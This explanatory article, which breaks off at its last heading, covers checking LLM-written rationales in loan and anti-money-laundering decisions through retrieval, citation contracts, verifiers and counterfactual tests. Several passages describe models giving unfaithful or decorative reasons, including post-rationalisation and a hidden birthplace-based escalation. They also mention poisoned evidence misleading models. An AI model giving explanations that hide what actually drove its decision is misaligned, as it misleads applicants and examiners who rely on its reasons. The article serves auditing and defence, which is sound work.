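# Evidence-Based Explanations from Language Models in Regulated Decisions: Citations, Retrieval and Counterfactual Checks

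## Why a language model's explanation is risky in an audited decision

A large language model (LLM), such as ChatGPT or Claude, is a program trained on a large body of text to produce text in reply to a prompt. Banks, lenders, public agencies and law firms are starting to use LLMs to write rationales, the written reasons for a decision or recommendation. In regulated work, someone with the power to reverse the decision or penalise the organisation responsible may review those reasons months or years later. *Explainable AML Triage with LLMs* (Torres, Cheng and Hu, 2026) argues that when bank staff sort money-laundering alerts, a convincing but wrong rationale becomes a compliance problem once it influences a decision without verifiable evidence.

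### One file, three readers

In an invented but ordinary case, someone applies for a car loan. Under section 4.2 of its lending policy, the lender refuses applicants whose monthly debt payments exceed 43% of their income, and this applicant's payments come to 48%. The credit report also shows one missed payment, in March. The lender's system recommends refusal, an LLM writes a paragraph of reasons, and an employee signs it off. The lender then stores the application, credit report, policy text, recommendation and paragraph.

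The applicant wants to know why they were refused, so that they can dispute any false fact in the file or try to fix a real problem before applying again. US law obliges the lender to give a refused applicant its reasons. The internal reviewer reads the paragraph before the decision goes out, usually with a queue of other files waiting, and needs to see each fact next to its evidence, along with anything that is missing or that points the other way. The outside examiner, from a banking supervisor for instance, reads the file much later. The examiner needs the decision to be auditable, meaning that the stored records are enough to reconstruct what the lender decided, on what evidence and with which version of the system. An examiner also compares files, and will ask why another applicant at 48% got the loan.

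The same paragraph can therefore serve one of these people well and fail another, and the conflict is sharper in money-laundering work. Monitoring software flags a customer's transfers, and an analyst dismisses the alert, keeps watching the account or escalates the case, which may end in a report to the authorities. The analyst's supervisor and the examiner need the full reasoning, and Torres and colleagues note that regulators increasingly expect an audit trail for the alerts a bank closes as well as for those it escalates. The bank generally may not tell the customer that a report exists, since a warning would give a guilty customer time to move the money. A bank that both lends and monitors accounts must therefore explain a lending decision to one customer while not disclosing a report to another, and a prompt that only asks an LLM to "explain the decision" doesn't specify who the explanation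 is for.

### How an LLM produces a rationale

During training, a language model learns to predict the next token in a text, where a token is a word or a piece of one. The training procedure compares each prediction with the actual next token and adjusts the network's parameters to reduce the difference, repeating this billions of times. *Hallucinations de l'IA*, from the French technology site Clubic, describes this process and adds that the model learns both factual knowledge and the forms in which people present information. To write, the trained model predicts a token, adds it to the text, and predicts again.

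A loan refusal typically gives a ratio, a threshold and a reference to a numbered section of a policy. A language model can write a plausible refusal whether or not the ratio and the section are right, because it doesn't look anything up unless engineers add a retrieval step. The invented details are commonly called "hallucinations", which Clubic describes as a convenient anthropomorphism because the machine has no experiences and no intention to lie.

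Besides false statements, a separate problem is how the explanation relates to the decision, which depends on how the lender built the system.

In one arrangement, a separate program makes the decision and the LLM writes the explanation afterwards. *VERITYGATE* (Gupta, 2026) describes this arrangement as increasingly common and gives credit-card recommendations, treatment suggestions and loan risk assessments as examples. Anything the LLM can correctly report about the decision has to come from the prompt. If the prompt contains only the application and the outcome, the LLM will give whatever reasons usually accompany such an outcome.

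In the other arrangement, the LLM makes the recommendation and writes the reasons in the same reply. Although the same network produces both, the reasons are further output rather than a record of the calculation that led to the recommendation. If the recommendation comes first, the LLM then generates reasons that fit it. If the reasons come first, they do influence the recommendation, but another fact in the prompt, such as the applicant's postcode, can also influence it without appearing in the reasons.

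An explanation is plausible if a reader finds it convincing, whether or not it describes how the system reached the decision. It is faithful if it names what actually influenced the decision. An explanation can be both, but reading it only tests whether it is plausible. Even an experienced loan officer, who knows that a 48% debt ratio would be a good reason to refuse a loan, cannot tell from the explanation whether it was the reason.

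A second LLM is not an obvious substitute for that reader. Gupta had OpenAI's GPT-4o compare explanations that had passed a mechanical check with unchecked explanations written without the detailed evidence, and GPT-4o preferred the unchecked ones. The result is shaky, because GPT-4o picked whichever text came first in 83% of calls and had no access to the evidence. Still, it does not support measuring faithfulness by asking which text reads better.

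### Four failures

Explanations go wrong in four ways that are easy to run together. In the loan file they would look like this:

- An invented source: the rationale cites section 9.4 of the lending policy, and the policy ends at section 8.
- A real source that does not support the claim: the rationale cites the credit report for "three missed payments", and the report shows one.
- A supported claim that played no part in the decision: the rationale cites the missed payment in March, correctly, but the scoring program never used payment history.
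- A true reason that is useless to the reader: "Your application did not meet our lending criteria."

The second error takes longer to find than the first. A search of the policy's table of contents shows that section 9.4 does not exist, but to find that the missed payments are invented, somebody has to open the credit report and compare it with the sentence. Hicks (2026) makes the same distinction for lawyers in *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records*. She writes for the Free Law Project, an American non-profit that offers software to match citations against more than 18 million in its collection and flag those it cannot find. She says explicitly that the software does not check whether a case supports the point, which takes "a careful read".

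A language model's explanation may cite a missed payment that had no effect on the decision, and a reviewer cannot detect this by reading the explanation. The source exists, the explanation matches it, and a sensible lender might well have considered the missed payment. Detecting the problem requires evidence about the system's behaviour. In one common form, which researchers call post-rationalisation, the system produces an answer first and then attaches a reason or citation that contributed nothing to it.

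A useless reason differs from the others because its usefulness depends on the reader. "Debt ratio above the limit in section 4.2" is a good note for an internal reviewer who has the policy open, but an applicant who has never seen the policy can't learn from it what the limit is or how far over it they are.

### Documented incidents

In November 2022, Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for people travelling after a death in the family. According to the reply, a customer who had already travelled could claim the reduced rate within 90 days of the ticket's issue. The reply linked to a policy page on the same site, but that policy did not allow claims after travel. Moffatt paid C$1,630.36 for two flights and applied within the 90 days, but did not get the refund. *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims decision by British Columbia's Civil Resolution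 Tribunal, held the airline liable for negligent misrepresentation and ordered it to pay C$812.02, including C$650.88 in damages.

The answer in this case had a working link to a real source, so it would have passed a check only that the cited page existed. Air Canada argued that Moffatt could have found the correct information elsewhere on its website. The tribunal member, Christopher Rivers, saw no reason why customers should have to check one part of a website against another, so the accurate page behind the link did not excuse the inaccurate sentence. The airline's contractual defence failed for a related reason. Air Canada made claims about the content of its tariff but never filed the text.

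It is unclear whether the chatbot in the Air Canada case was an LLM, although Gupta lists the case among the harms of LLM error. The Civil Resolution Tribunal noted that Air Canada provided no information about the nature of its chatbot, which may have been something much simpler.

The record for generative AI is far larger. Damien Charlotin, a researcher at HEC Paris, maintains *AI Hallucination Cases*, a public database of court and tribunal decisions. It covers decisions where the court found or implied that a party relied on AI-invented material, plus some where AI use was alleged but not confirmed. Vaquill (2026), a company that sells legal data, gives the latest exact count, which was 2,184 cases on 10 October 2026, including 1,492 in the United States. In mid-November Hicks put the total at more than 2,000, with more than 800 involving licensed lawyers. Most of the others involve people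 who represent themselves.

Legal Reader's *AI "Hallucinations" Are Now Showing Up in Court Filings* (2026) reports an analysis by the firm LawDistrict of 3,609 documented errors. In 53% the cited case did not exist, in 26% a real case did not match its description, and in 20% the quotation was false. Checking only that the cited case exists could therefore miss nearly half of the errors.

Two of the cases show how attempts to correct fake citations can go wrong. In *Mata v. Avianca*, the 2023 New York case that made the problem famous, the lawyers responded to a challenge to their citations by filing copies of the opinions. ChatGPT had generated those too, as Charlotin records, and the judge imposed a $5,000 penalty. In *Couvrette v. Wisnovsky*, a federal case in Oregon, someone deleted the fake cases from a filing but left in the statements of law they had been cited to support. The court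 called this a cover-up, according to Vaquill.

Charlotin's total is not an error rate, because nobody knows how many AI-assisted filings went unchallenged. It also includes mere warnings. By Vaquill's count, 466 of the 587 American entries that involve a lawyer list the AI tool as "Implied" or "Unidentified". A growing total doesn't prove that the problem is getting worse, either. The total rose by 729 between 17 May and 10 October, yet Keckley (2026), in *Scholar Warns AI Pitfalls Can Go Beyond Hallucinations*, reports that the number of cases worldwide fell in both the second and the third quarter of the year. Late discoveries of older decisions may explain part of the difference.

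Government lawyers have made the same mistake. In November 2026 the Guardian reported that a senior prosecutor for the Crown Prosecution Service, which brings most criminal prosecutions in England and Wales, had cited a non-existent case to the High Court. According to the report, as quoted in *AI 'hallucinations' in court?* (guestposter, 2026), two High Court judges called her explanation "unsatisfactory", and the Guardian understood that the reference came from an AI response to an internet search, though the court made no such finding. The service had already apologised to the High Court that summer over two AI-invented cases in extradition appeals, according to *У британських судах знайшли десятки справ із вигаданими ШІ законами* (GSMinfo, 2026), a Ukrainian summary of the Guardian's reporting.

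A judge can reject a prosecutor's argument, but invented authorities have also appeared in the reasons for decisions. Charlotin lists a Quebec arbitration award that a court annulled in April 2026 because it relied on authorities that did not exist. In May, the Supreme Court of Georgia vacated a trial court's order in *Payne v. State*, and Charlotin's entry names both a prosecutor and a judge as users of AI.

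All of these incidents involve an invented source or a source that does not support the claim. They provide little evidence of how often the other two failures occur, because public records of AI error collect the errors that are visible in documents. A judge can look up a case but cannot tell from a brief which facts affected a model's output, and the press seldom reports on a vague refusal letter.

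### Three safeguards

In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), software searches a document collection for passages relevant to the case, places the best matches in the prompt, and asks the model to write from them. For the loan file, the search would narrow the collection to this applicant's records and the policy version in force, rank the passages by how closely their meaning fits the question, and pass on perhaps a dozen. Those labelled items are the evidence bundle. RAG mainly reduces invented sources, since a model with the real section 4.2 in its prompt is less likely to make up a section 9.4. It also makes unsupported claims less likely, because the model can copy the correct wording, but it doesn't rule out either error. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites research by Varun Magesh and colleagues, published in 2025, in which legal research systems built on RAG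 hallucinated at rates of 17% to 33%. When Gupta gave models the complete evidence for 150 explanations each, GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, still made six errors in which the evidence identifier did not exist. Retrieval can also miss the one policy paragraph that matters, and the model will then write a fluent explanation from the rest.

A citation contract is a required output format in which each material claim names identifiers from the evidence bundle. The sentence "debt payments are 48% of income" might have to carry the labels F3, for the income record, and F7, for the credit report. A program called a verifier rejects the output if either label is missing from the bundle. The system may then allow a repair pass, one further attempt in which the prompt lists the failed checks. This nearly solves the problem of invented sources, as long as the model declares its sources, because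 the verifier only has to check whether a label appears on a list. For unsupported claims, the contract only shows the reviewer where to look. A stricter contract can have the verifier compare numbers and names as well, but Gupta points out that his own verifier inspects only the fields that the model fills in, so it misses any figure that appears only in the prose.

Neither of these safeguards can detect a claim that is supported by evidence but played no part in the decision. A counterfactual check tests for this by changing or removing a fact, running the system again, and seeing whether the decision and rationale change as the explanation implies. For example, if the rationale gives a 48% debt ratio as the reason for refusal, one can lower the ratio to 38%, leave everything else unchanged, and rerun the file. Torres and colleagues, whose system for money-laundering alerts combines all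 three safeguards, check whether the decision changes as expected and whether the cited evidence changes with it. A rationale that still cites a deleted record fails the check.

If the system still refuses after the tester lowers the ratio to 38%, the ratio may not have mattered, or the ratio and the missed payment may each have been enough for a refusal. Telling these apart takes two more runs, one that removes only the missed payment and one that changes both facts. If the system refuses in the first and approves in the second, each ground was enough by itself. LLM output can also vary between identical runs, so a single changed decision may be noise. If a separate program makes the decision, the tester has to rerun that program as well as the LLM. Otherwise, the check will only show that the text follows the prompt.

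A reason can pass all of these checks and still be useless to the applicant. "Debt payments of 48% exceed the 43% limit in section 4.2 (F3, F7)" may cite real records, match them, and name the fact that decided the case. That gives the reviewer what they need, but the applicant may want to know whether paying off one credit card would be enough. The lender could find out by rerunning the file without that debt, but only if someone thinks to ask, and the applicant will learn the answer only if someone puts it in the letter.

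## Money-laundering alerts: retrieved evidence and required citations

### Why most alerts are false alarms

Banks' transaction-monitoring software often uses simple rules, such as "three or more cash deposits of $9,000 to $10,000 within 14 days", and raises an alert when an account matches one. In triage, the first human decision about the alert, an analyst dismisses it if the activity has an ordinary explanation, keeps monitoring the account if the evidence is unclear, or escalates the alert to a fuller investigation.

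Most alerts are false alarms. *A synthetic data set to benchmark anti-money laundering methods* (Jensen, Ferwerda and colleagues, 2023) says the rate can reach 95% to 98%, while *Detecting Financial Crimes*, a white paper on monitoring software, puts the average at about 90% to 95%. *Getting to Effectiveness*, a 2018 study by the Bank Policy Institute, an industry body, covered 19 of the institute's member banks. In 2017 these banks had about 16 million alerts and filed just over 640,000 suspicious activity reports, or roughly one report for every 25 alerts. That ratio is only a rough guide to the false-alarm rate, because one report can draw on several alerts and some reports begin with a tip from branch staff. The banks employed over 14,000 people on anti-money-laundering work. Even if all of them did nothing but triage, each would have had about 1,100 alerts a year to handle.

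False alerts are common partly because few customers launder money, so even a low error rate among the many honest customers can produce more false alerts than correct ones. Suppose that 100 of a bank's 100,000 business customers launder money, and that a rule flags 90 of them and 2% of the 99,900 honest customers. It raises 90 correct alerts and 1,998 false ones, so about 96% of its alerts are false.

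In its July 2024 *Statement on Effective Monitoring for Suspicious Activity, Part I*, the Wolfsberg Group, an association of international banks, says that supervision makes the imbalance worse. It says banks keep rules that almost never lead to an escalation because supervisors expect them to cover every known warning sign. Banks also hesitate to drop any rule that once produced a report, according to the group, and they file "defensive" reports when they cannot fully verify that a transaction was legitimate. The group has an interest in lighter supervision, but the incentive it describes is plausible, because a missing report exposes a bank to action by its regulator, whereas a needless one mostly takes up staff time.

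An analyst who dismisses an alert still has to read the file and write down why, and banks hope to give this work to LLMs. The 2024 statement described LLMs as in their infancy in this field. The group's follow-up, *The Wolfsberg Statement on Effective Monitoring for Suspicious Activity, Part II*, already suggests having them write summaries for investigators and propose next steps. Torres and colleagues built a system whose LLM also recommends whether to dismiss, monitor or escalate an alert, though the analyst remains responsible for the decision.

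### A constructed alert

The following invented alert is small enough to trace through the whole system. A café makes nine cash deposits of $9,600 between 14 and 25 September 2026, one on every weekday except the 23rd, for a total of $86,400 in 12 days. The café had told its bank to expect $20,000 of cash a month.

The size of the deposits matters because a US bank must file a report when a customer deals in more than $10,000 of cash in one day. Structuring, which is unlawful, means breaking up a larger sum to avoid that report, as JD Supra's *FinCEN Clarifies Suspicious Activity Reporting Requirements* explains. It is also a common reason for alerts, accounting for 18% of them at the banks in the Bank Policy Institute's study that recorded alerts by type. The café's deposits are also well above $5,000, the level at which banks must generally report a transaction they have identified as suspicious,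 according to GAO, the audit agency of the US Congress.

Deposits just under $10,000 are not suspicious in themselves, though. FinCEN, the US Treasury's financial-crime bureau, and four banking regulators addressed this point in October 2025 in *Frequently Asked Questions Regarding Suspicious Activity Reporting Requirements*. According to a law firm's summary, Norton Rose Fulbright's *FinCEN and federal banking agencies issue clarifying FAQs on suspicious activity*, a bank has to report such deposits only if it knows, suspects or has reason to suspect that the customer designed them to evade the reporting rules, or if they meet another of the criteria for suspicion. A useful rationale for the café therefore needs more than the figure of $9,600.

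### From the alert to the evidence bundle

The system of Torres and colleagues stores everything the LLM may cite as separate evidence items. An item can be a piece of policy, a field from the customer's profile, the details of the rule that raised the alert, a group of transactions, or notes on a past case. Each item has a stable identifier, a source type, an effective date, an access label that determines who may see it, and a fixed text for search and citation. Some items also have separate fields for amounts, times and counterparties, so that software can check a figure without interpreting a sentence.

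Retrieval starts by filtering out items that the user has no permission to see or that belong to the wrong customer, time window, type of rule, place or product. A semantic search then ranks the remaining items by how close they are in meaning to a query built from the alert. Typically, a model turns the query and each item into lists of numbers, or vectors, *q* and *e*, which point in similar directions when the texts have similar meanings. The software ranks the items by the cosine of the angle between the two vectors, (*q* · *e*) / (‖*q*‖ ‖*e*‖). A paragraph about "splitting deposits" can then rank high for a query about "structuring" even though the words differ.

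Ranking by meaning alone would place an irrelevant policy note high in the café's results. The National Law Review's *FinCEN Reissues Geographic Targeting Order for Money Services Businesses* describes a Treasury order, reissued in September 2026, that requires currency exchanges, cheque cashers and similar businesses in parts of Texas and New Mexico to report cash transactions of $1,000 or more. A policy note on that order would seem highly relevant because it would discuss cash, thresholds and reports, but the order does not cover a café's deposits at a bank. A filter on the product line would remove the note before the ranking starts.

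After ranking the items, the system fills a fixed quota for each type of evidence: policy, customer background, transactions and similar past cases. Without quotas, nine nearly identical deposit records could take up most of the bundle and leave no room for the policy that makes them relevant. The system also drops near-duplicates. Torres and colleagues tuned the number of items and the quotas on a set of alerts reserved for this purpose, weighing coverage against prompt length, but do not report the chosen values.

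Superseded policy needs its own rule because the old and new versions of a paragraph are often nearly identical and rank almost equally in retrieval. For example, version 6 of the bank's policy might have told analysts to report every run of deposits just under $10,000, while version 7, in force since January 2026, requires a further reason to suspect evasion. The system gives priority to the most recent version in force and leaves out superseded ones "where possible". This is weaker than its rule on access labels, which allows no exceptions.

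The $10,000 threshold could change. Mondaq's *The "Streamline Act" Seeks To Raise Reporting Thresholds* describes a Senate bill of October 2025 that would raise it to $30,000. Hill (2026), in *Bessent Teases Higher AML Reporting Thresholds For Banks*, reports the Treasury secretary telling a House panel in September 2026 that the administration was moving towards looser reporting requirements. If the threshold rises, someone who reruns the café's alert two years later will need the policy that applied in September 2026, and a search for the latest version will return the wrong one. The filter should compare the policy's date with the alert's, though storing the bundle itself is safer still.

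For the café, retrieval might produce this bundle:

| Identifier | Source type | Date | Access label | Content |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | Alert trigger | 25 Sep 2026 | AML staff | Rule: three or more cash deposits of $9,000 to $10,000 within 14 days |
| T1 | Transactions | 14–25 Sep 2026 | AML staff | Nine cash deposits of $9,600, on nine different days; total $86,400 |
| K1 | Customer profile | 3 Feb 2025 | AML staff | Café; declared cash of $20,000 a month |
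| P1 | Policy, version 7 | 5 Jan 2026 | All staff | Repeated cash deposits just under $10,000 may be structuring. Escalate if there is a further reason to suspect evasion, such as cash far above the declared amount |
| H1 | Past case | 11 Nov 2025 | AML staff | Restaurant with repeated deposits just under $10,000; analyst dismissed the alert after catering invoices explained the cash |

(AML stands for anti-money laundering.)

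A real bank would already have such records. Torres and colleagues had to make many of theirs, because their main data set, SynthAML, contains no policies or customer profiles. Jensen and colleagues generated SynthAML from the alerts of a Danish bank, Spar Nord. It includes the date and outcome of each alert, and the time, direction, type and size of each transaction. For confidentiality, the size is a rescaled logarithm, such as 1.83, instead of an amount in kroner, so checks of amounts on this data cannot compare actual sums of money. Torres and colleagues wrote the policy notes themselves and generated the case summaries from the transaction data. They list the main counterparties as an example of what the summaries included, but the published data set has no field for counterparties. It is unclear where these came from, although AMLSim, a simulator they also used, does generate networks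 of accounts.

### The triage record

The LLM receives the bundle as labelled blocks, with an instruction to use only those identifiers when it states a fact. In place of a free-form explanation, the citation contract requires a record with these fields:

- the disposition, which is dismiss, monitor or escalate;
- a confidence score, ideally calibrated, so that about 70% of the recommendations with a score of 0.7 prove correct;
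- optionally, a ranked list of suspected typologies, the standard patterns of money laundering, which helps the bank send the alert to the right team;
- a short rationale with citations;
- the identifiers of the supporting evidence;
- the identifiers of contradicting or missing evidence;
- recommended next actions, such as requesting information, looking further back in time or checking related accounts.

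The field for contradicting or missing evidence keeps the LLM from presenting only the evidence for its own recommendation. It also shows the analyst what remains unknown, which in triage can matter as much as what is known. For example, the café's deposits would look less suspicious if the owner had invoices for a large catering job. Missing evidence is harder to check because a document nobody has found has no identifier. The LLM has to describe it in words, and software cannot look up that description in the bundle.

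Torres and colleagues are not entirely consistent about how many citations the rationale needs. Their general requirement is evidence for every material claim, but their concrete rule for the text is at least one reference in each paragraph. A paragraph with four claims and one citation would satisfy the rule and leave the reviewer to find sources for the other three. In the café example, the LLM cites something in every sentence. Its first draft recommends escalation and gives this rationale:

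1. The café deposited $96,400 in cash between 14 and 25 September, in nine deposits of $9,600 (T1).
2. Its declared cash is $20,000 a month (K1).
3. The deposits matched the rule for three or more cash deposits of $9,000 to $10,000 within 14 days (A1).
4. Under the bank's policy, repeated deposits just under $10,000 may be structuring, and cash far above the declared amount is a reason to escalate (P1, P4).
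5. An analyst dismissed an alert about a restaurant with similar deposits after catering invoices explained the cash (H1).

### Verification and repair

The verifier first looks up the cited identifiers, and P4 fails at this step. It then checks amounts, dates, the order of events and any threshold comparisons against the text or fields of the cited items.

Checking the figures is harder than checking the identifiers, because the program has to find "$96,400" in a sentence, treat it as a total and compare it with the right field. If T1 listed only the nine separate deposits, a program that simply searched T1 for the stated figure would reject even the correct total, $86,400, because it would not appear there. The bank must either store the total, as in this bundle, or have the verifier add up the deposits.

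Torres and colleagues also want the verifier to reject "unsupported claims", but they do not explain how a program would recognise an unsupported claim that has a real identifier and correct figures. Gupta's verifier for credit-card recommendations is stricter and has a fixed set of claim types, with a separate check for each.

For the café, the verifier rejects the draft with two messages:

- P4 is not in the evidence bundle.
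- The total of $96,400 conflicts with T1, in which nine deposits of $9,600 come to $86,400.

In the repair pass, the LLM rewrites the record with these messages in its prompt. A bare rejection would leave the LLM to guess which of the five sentences was wrong, and it might change a correct one. The corrected record could look like this:

| Field | Content |
|---|---|
| Disposition | Escalate |
| Confidence | 0.7 |
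| Suspected typology | Structuring |
| Rationale | The café deposited $86,400 in cash between 14 and 25 September, in nine deposits of $9,600 (T1). Its declared cash is $20,000 a month (K1). The deposits matched the rule for three or more cash deposits of $9,000 to $10,000 within 14 days (A1). Under the bank's policy, repeated deposits just under $10,000 may be structuring, and cash far above the declared amount is a reason to escalate (P1). An analyst dismissed an alert about a restaurant with similar deposits after catering invoices explained the cash (H1). |
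| Supporting evidence | T1, K1, A1, P1 |
| Contradicting evidence | H1 |
| Missing evidence | Invoices or till records that would account for the extra cash |
| Next actions | Obtain invoices and till records; review the previous six months of deposits; check related accounts |

Deleting P4 does no harm here because P1 contains everything in the sentence. If the LLM had cited only P4, it could have passed the first check by keeping the sentence and citing P1 instead, even if P1 were unrelated to it. The Oregon court filing with the deleted citations had a similar defect.

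Each repair pass is another call to the LLM, which adds cost and delay, so Torres and colleagues recommend allowing only a few. They don't specify what happens to a record that still fails after the last pass. The safest course would be to give the analyst the alert and the bundle without the recommendation. Some false identifiers seem to survive the repairs, because the full system's reported citation validity is 0.98, and it would be exactly 1 if the system released only records that passed the identifier check. However, the researchers may have measured validity before the repairs, which would also explain the lower score.

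### Scoring the draft

Citation validity is the fraction of cited identifiers that exist in the bundle. The café's first draft cites six identifiers (T1, K1, A1, P1, P4 and H1), and all but P4 exist, so its citation validity is 5/6, or 0.83.

In this system, evidence support is the share of sentences in the rationale whose cited evidence contains the names and figures they mention. The first sentence fails because $96,400 is not in T1. The fourth passes despite the false identifier, because P1 contains the $10,000 threshold. Evidence support is therefore 4/5, or 0.80. The corrected record scores 1 on both measures.

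Torres and colleagues also define a stricter test, coverage of decision drivers. The main reasons given for an escalation must be supported by at least one policy or typology item and at least one item about the customer, the transactions or a past case. The café's record passes because it cites P1 from the first group and T1 and K1 from the second. A rationale that only quoted the policy would fail, and so would one that only listed the deposits, since it wouldn't explain why they matter. The researchers also count the items cited per alert, because each extra citation gives the analyst more to read.

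High scores on the first two measures are easier to get than they may seem. Citation validity doesn't count missing citations, so a rationale with ten claims and only one citation scores 1 if that citation's identifier is real. The definition of evidence support doesn't settle whether a sentence like "This pattern is highly suspicious (T1)" counts as supported, since it contains no name or figure to look for. Evidence support also gives every failed sentence the same weight, whether a date is off by a day or an amount is off by a factor of ten.

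### Errors that pass the checks

Suppose the café's insurer covers cash on its way to the bank only up to $10,000 a trip, and the owner sent the bank a letter about this two years ago. That would be an innocent reason for depositing $9,600 at a time. But an employee filed the letter under the owner's personal customer number, so the customer filter excludes it. The corrected record still passes every check, because the verifier compares it with the bundle, which doesn't include the letter. The field for missing evidence doesn't help much either. The LLM listed invoices and till records there, which might explain how much cash there was, but nothing in the bundle pointed to insurance.

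Access labels can hide evidence in the same way. If only the café's account manager could open the file containing the letter, the system would correctly keep it out of the prompt, but the rationale would be just as incomplete. Torres and colleagues want retrieval to expose only the minimum evidence needed for triage, which is sensible for customers' privacy but makes such gaps more likely. Experienced investigators could estimate how often this happens by searching the full records for a sample of alerts and noting what the bundles lacked.

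The verifier doesn't detect errors in the source data because it treats the bundle as correct. For example, the café might have won the catering contract for a sports ground in May and raised its declared cash to $200,000 a month, but an employee entered the new figure in another customer's profile. The sentence "Its declared cash is $20,000 a month (K1)" would then match its source but be false. At the true figure, $86,400 in 12 days would be about what the bank should expect, although the identical deposits would still need an explanation.

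An LLM can also misdescribe correct data if it misunderstands a label. In SynthAML, Jensen and colleagues define a credit as a transaction that reduces the customer's balance, which is the opposite of its meaning on a bank statement. An LLM that followed ordinary usage would describe a cash withdrawal as a cash deposit. The identifier, date and size would still match the record, so only a verifier that knew the data set's definition would catch the mistake.

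A false inference can pass the evidence-support check even if the LLM has read every item correctly. Suppose the LLM adds a sixth sentence to the café's rationale: "The owner kept each deposit at $9,600 so that the bank would not have to report it, since the threshold is $10,000 (T1, P1)." Both identifiers exist, T1 contains the $9,600 and P1 contains the $10,000, so the sentence counts as supported. But neither item gives the owner's motive, which the regulators' test depends on. If the insurer's letter is genuine, the sentence may well be false. Evidence support would miss this because it is based on matching names and figures, not on whether the sources imply the statement. Torres and colleagues call their support measures "imperfect proxies for auditability" and want experts to review the rationales. An expert reviewing this sentence would have to judge whether a list of deposits and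 a paragraph of policy are enough to establish what the owner intended.

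## Money-laundering alerts: counterfactual checks and reported results

The café's corrected record cites K1, the customer profile, to show that the café declared only $20,000 of cash a month. The citation is accurate, but the LLM might have recommended escalation whatever K1 contained. Torres and colleagues call references of this kind "decorative citations" and use two kinds of counterfactual check to find them. A decision counterfactual is a small change to the facts that reverses the recommendation. An evidence counterfactual removes or replaces a cited item in the bundle to see whether the recommendation and the rationale change.

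### Searching for an edit that flips the decision

Let *a* be the alert with its evidence, *f*(*a*) the recommendation, and *a* ⊕ δ the alert after an edit δ. The system looks for a small, plausible edit that changes the recommendation, so that *f*(*a* ⊕ δ) ≠ *f*(*a*).

The search starts from the LLM's own reasons. Software reads the main supporting items from the triage record, and the LLM then proposes edits to those facts. Torres and colleagues allow only a few kinds of edit, such as switching a key indicator on or off, changing a counterparty's risk tier, adjusting a time window within policy limits, or deleting one suspicious path from the network of transfers. For the café, the LLM might propose these three:

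- raise the declared cash in K1 from $20,000 to $45,000 a month;
- replace the nine deposits of $9,600 with eight of $10,800, which keeps the total at $86,400 but puts every deposit above the reporting threshold;
- move the last deposit to 2 October, a week after the alert that it helped to trigger.

An edit budget limits the LLM to small edits. Torres and colleagues don't define what counts as one change, and the result depends on that definition. The second proposal, for example, alters a single pattern but rewrites every deposit record. Plausibility rules then reject impossible edits, such as those with negative amounts or inconsistent timestamps, including the third proposal.

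An edit can be possible and still be useless to an investigator. If seven of the nine deposits had been $8,990, only two would have fallen in the rule's range and there would have been no alert. That small edit has no bearing on whether the café is laundering money, and a money launderer could use it to avoid detection. Torres and colleagues accept that a mathematically small edit may be unrealistic in practice, and they want the bank to show counterfactuals only to authorised analysts and to log who sees them. Having the LLM propose the edits is a further weakness. *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries* (2025) reports that models asked for such edits usually make them far too large, and when asked for minimal ones make them too small to change the answer.

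### The validator

A separate program, the validator, then evaluates each surviving edit. It can be a set of rules that approximates the bank's policy, a small scoring model trained on labelled alerts, or both. Suppose the café's bank uses rules that dismiss an alert without repeated deposits just under $10,000, monitor one that has them, and escalate it if the deposits also exceed twice the declared monthly cash. The validator escalates the original alert because it has these repeated deposits and their total, $86,400, is more than the $40,000 limit. Changing the declared monthly cash to $45,000 raises the limit to $90,000, so the result becomes "monitor". Any declared amount of $43,200 or more gives the same result.

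Finally, the LLM runs again on the edited alert. The system accepts the edit if the validator's result has changed enough and the new rationale and its citations fit the edited facts. In this example, the LLM should give the declared cash as $45,000. The analyst receives the accepted edit as part of the record, perhaps as "If the café had declared $45,000 a month, the recommendation would be to monitor."

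But that sentence may be false. The validator changes its result at $43,200 because its rules set the threshold at twice the declared amount, whereas the policy paragraph in the LLM's prompt only mentions cash "far above the declared amount". The LLM may well still escalate at $45,000. In their summary of the procedure, Torres and colleagues require "the expected decision change", but their detailed acceptance rule requires only a change in the validator's result and a rationale that matches the new facts. Read literally, the rule accepts an edit that leaves the LLM's recommendation unchanged. The validator's recommendation can also stay the same, because a large enough change in its risk score is enough. The simplest remedy would be to require the LLM to change its recommendation in the re-run, and to report separately how often it agrees with the validator.

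### Removing or replacing the evidence

An evidence counterfactual needs no search. To test whether K1 matters, the system deletes it from the bundle and runs the LLM again. The bank's policy, P1, requires a further reason for suspicion before escalation, and the low declared cash in K1 was that reason. Without K1, the LLM should stop citing it, list the declared cash as missing evidence, and recommend monitoring. If the LLM still escalates because the cash is "well above the expected level", it is making a claim that the bundle no longer supports.

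The right response to deleting other items is less obvious. Deleting A1, the alert trigger, should change little, since T1 still lists the nine deposits. Without P1, the LLM may still escalate because it learned about structuring in training, and it is debatable whether that means the original citation had no effect on the recommendation. A recommendation can also stay the same after a deletion because the remaining evidence is sufficient. The tester therefore needs to write down the expected response before the re-run, because almost any result can look reasonable afterwards.

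Replacing an item tests the same thing in a different way. If the tester swaps K1 for a profile with declared cash of $200,000 a month, an LLM that relies on the profile should drop to "monitor". That response would pass the check, but it would be the wrong decision if the new figure were false. Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *RAG-Stress*, edited single assertions in retrieved evidence to support wrong answers, and found that models can abandon answers they got right without the evidence. A system may therefore be perfectly faithful to its evidence and still be easy to mislead. Torres and colleagues say that counterfactuals are a way to question the model's behaviour and do not prove it correct.

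### An uncited reason

Suppose the café's bundle contains one more item, K2, which gives the owner's country of birth. The country is on the bank's high-risk list, but P1 doesn't mention birthplace. The LLM writes the same record as before and doesn't cite K2. Every identifier exists and every figure matches, so citation validity and evidence support are both 1.

Either of two models could have written this record. Model A escalates because of the owner's birthplace alone. Model B escalates only if the owner comes from a high-risk country and the cash is far above the declared amount.

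| Declared cash (K1) | Owner's birthplace (K2) | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| $20,000 | High-risk country | Escalate | Escalate |
| $200,000 | High-risk country | Escalate | Monitor |
| $20,000 | Another country | Monitor | Monitor |

Model A fails when the declared cash is raised, because its recommendation stays the same. Model B passes, and in a sense deserves to, because the declared cash did affect its recommendation. But Model B would not have escalated a café with identical deposits and an owner born elsewhere. Nothing in the record shows this, and only a change to K2 reveals it. The system of Torres and colleagues takes its edits from the reasons that the LLM lists, so it would not make that change. An examiner who suspects discrimination would have to choose the edits independently, starting with facts that the rationale omits.

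### Three scores

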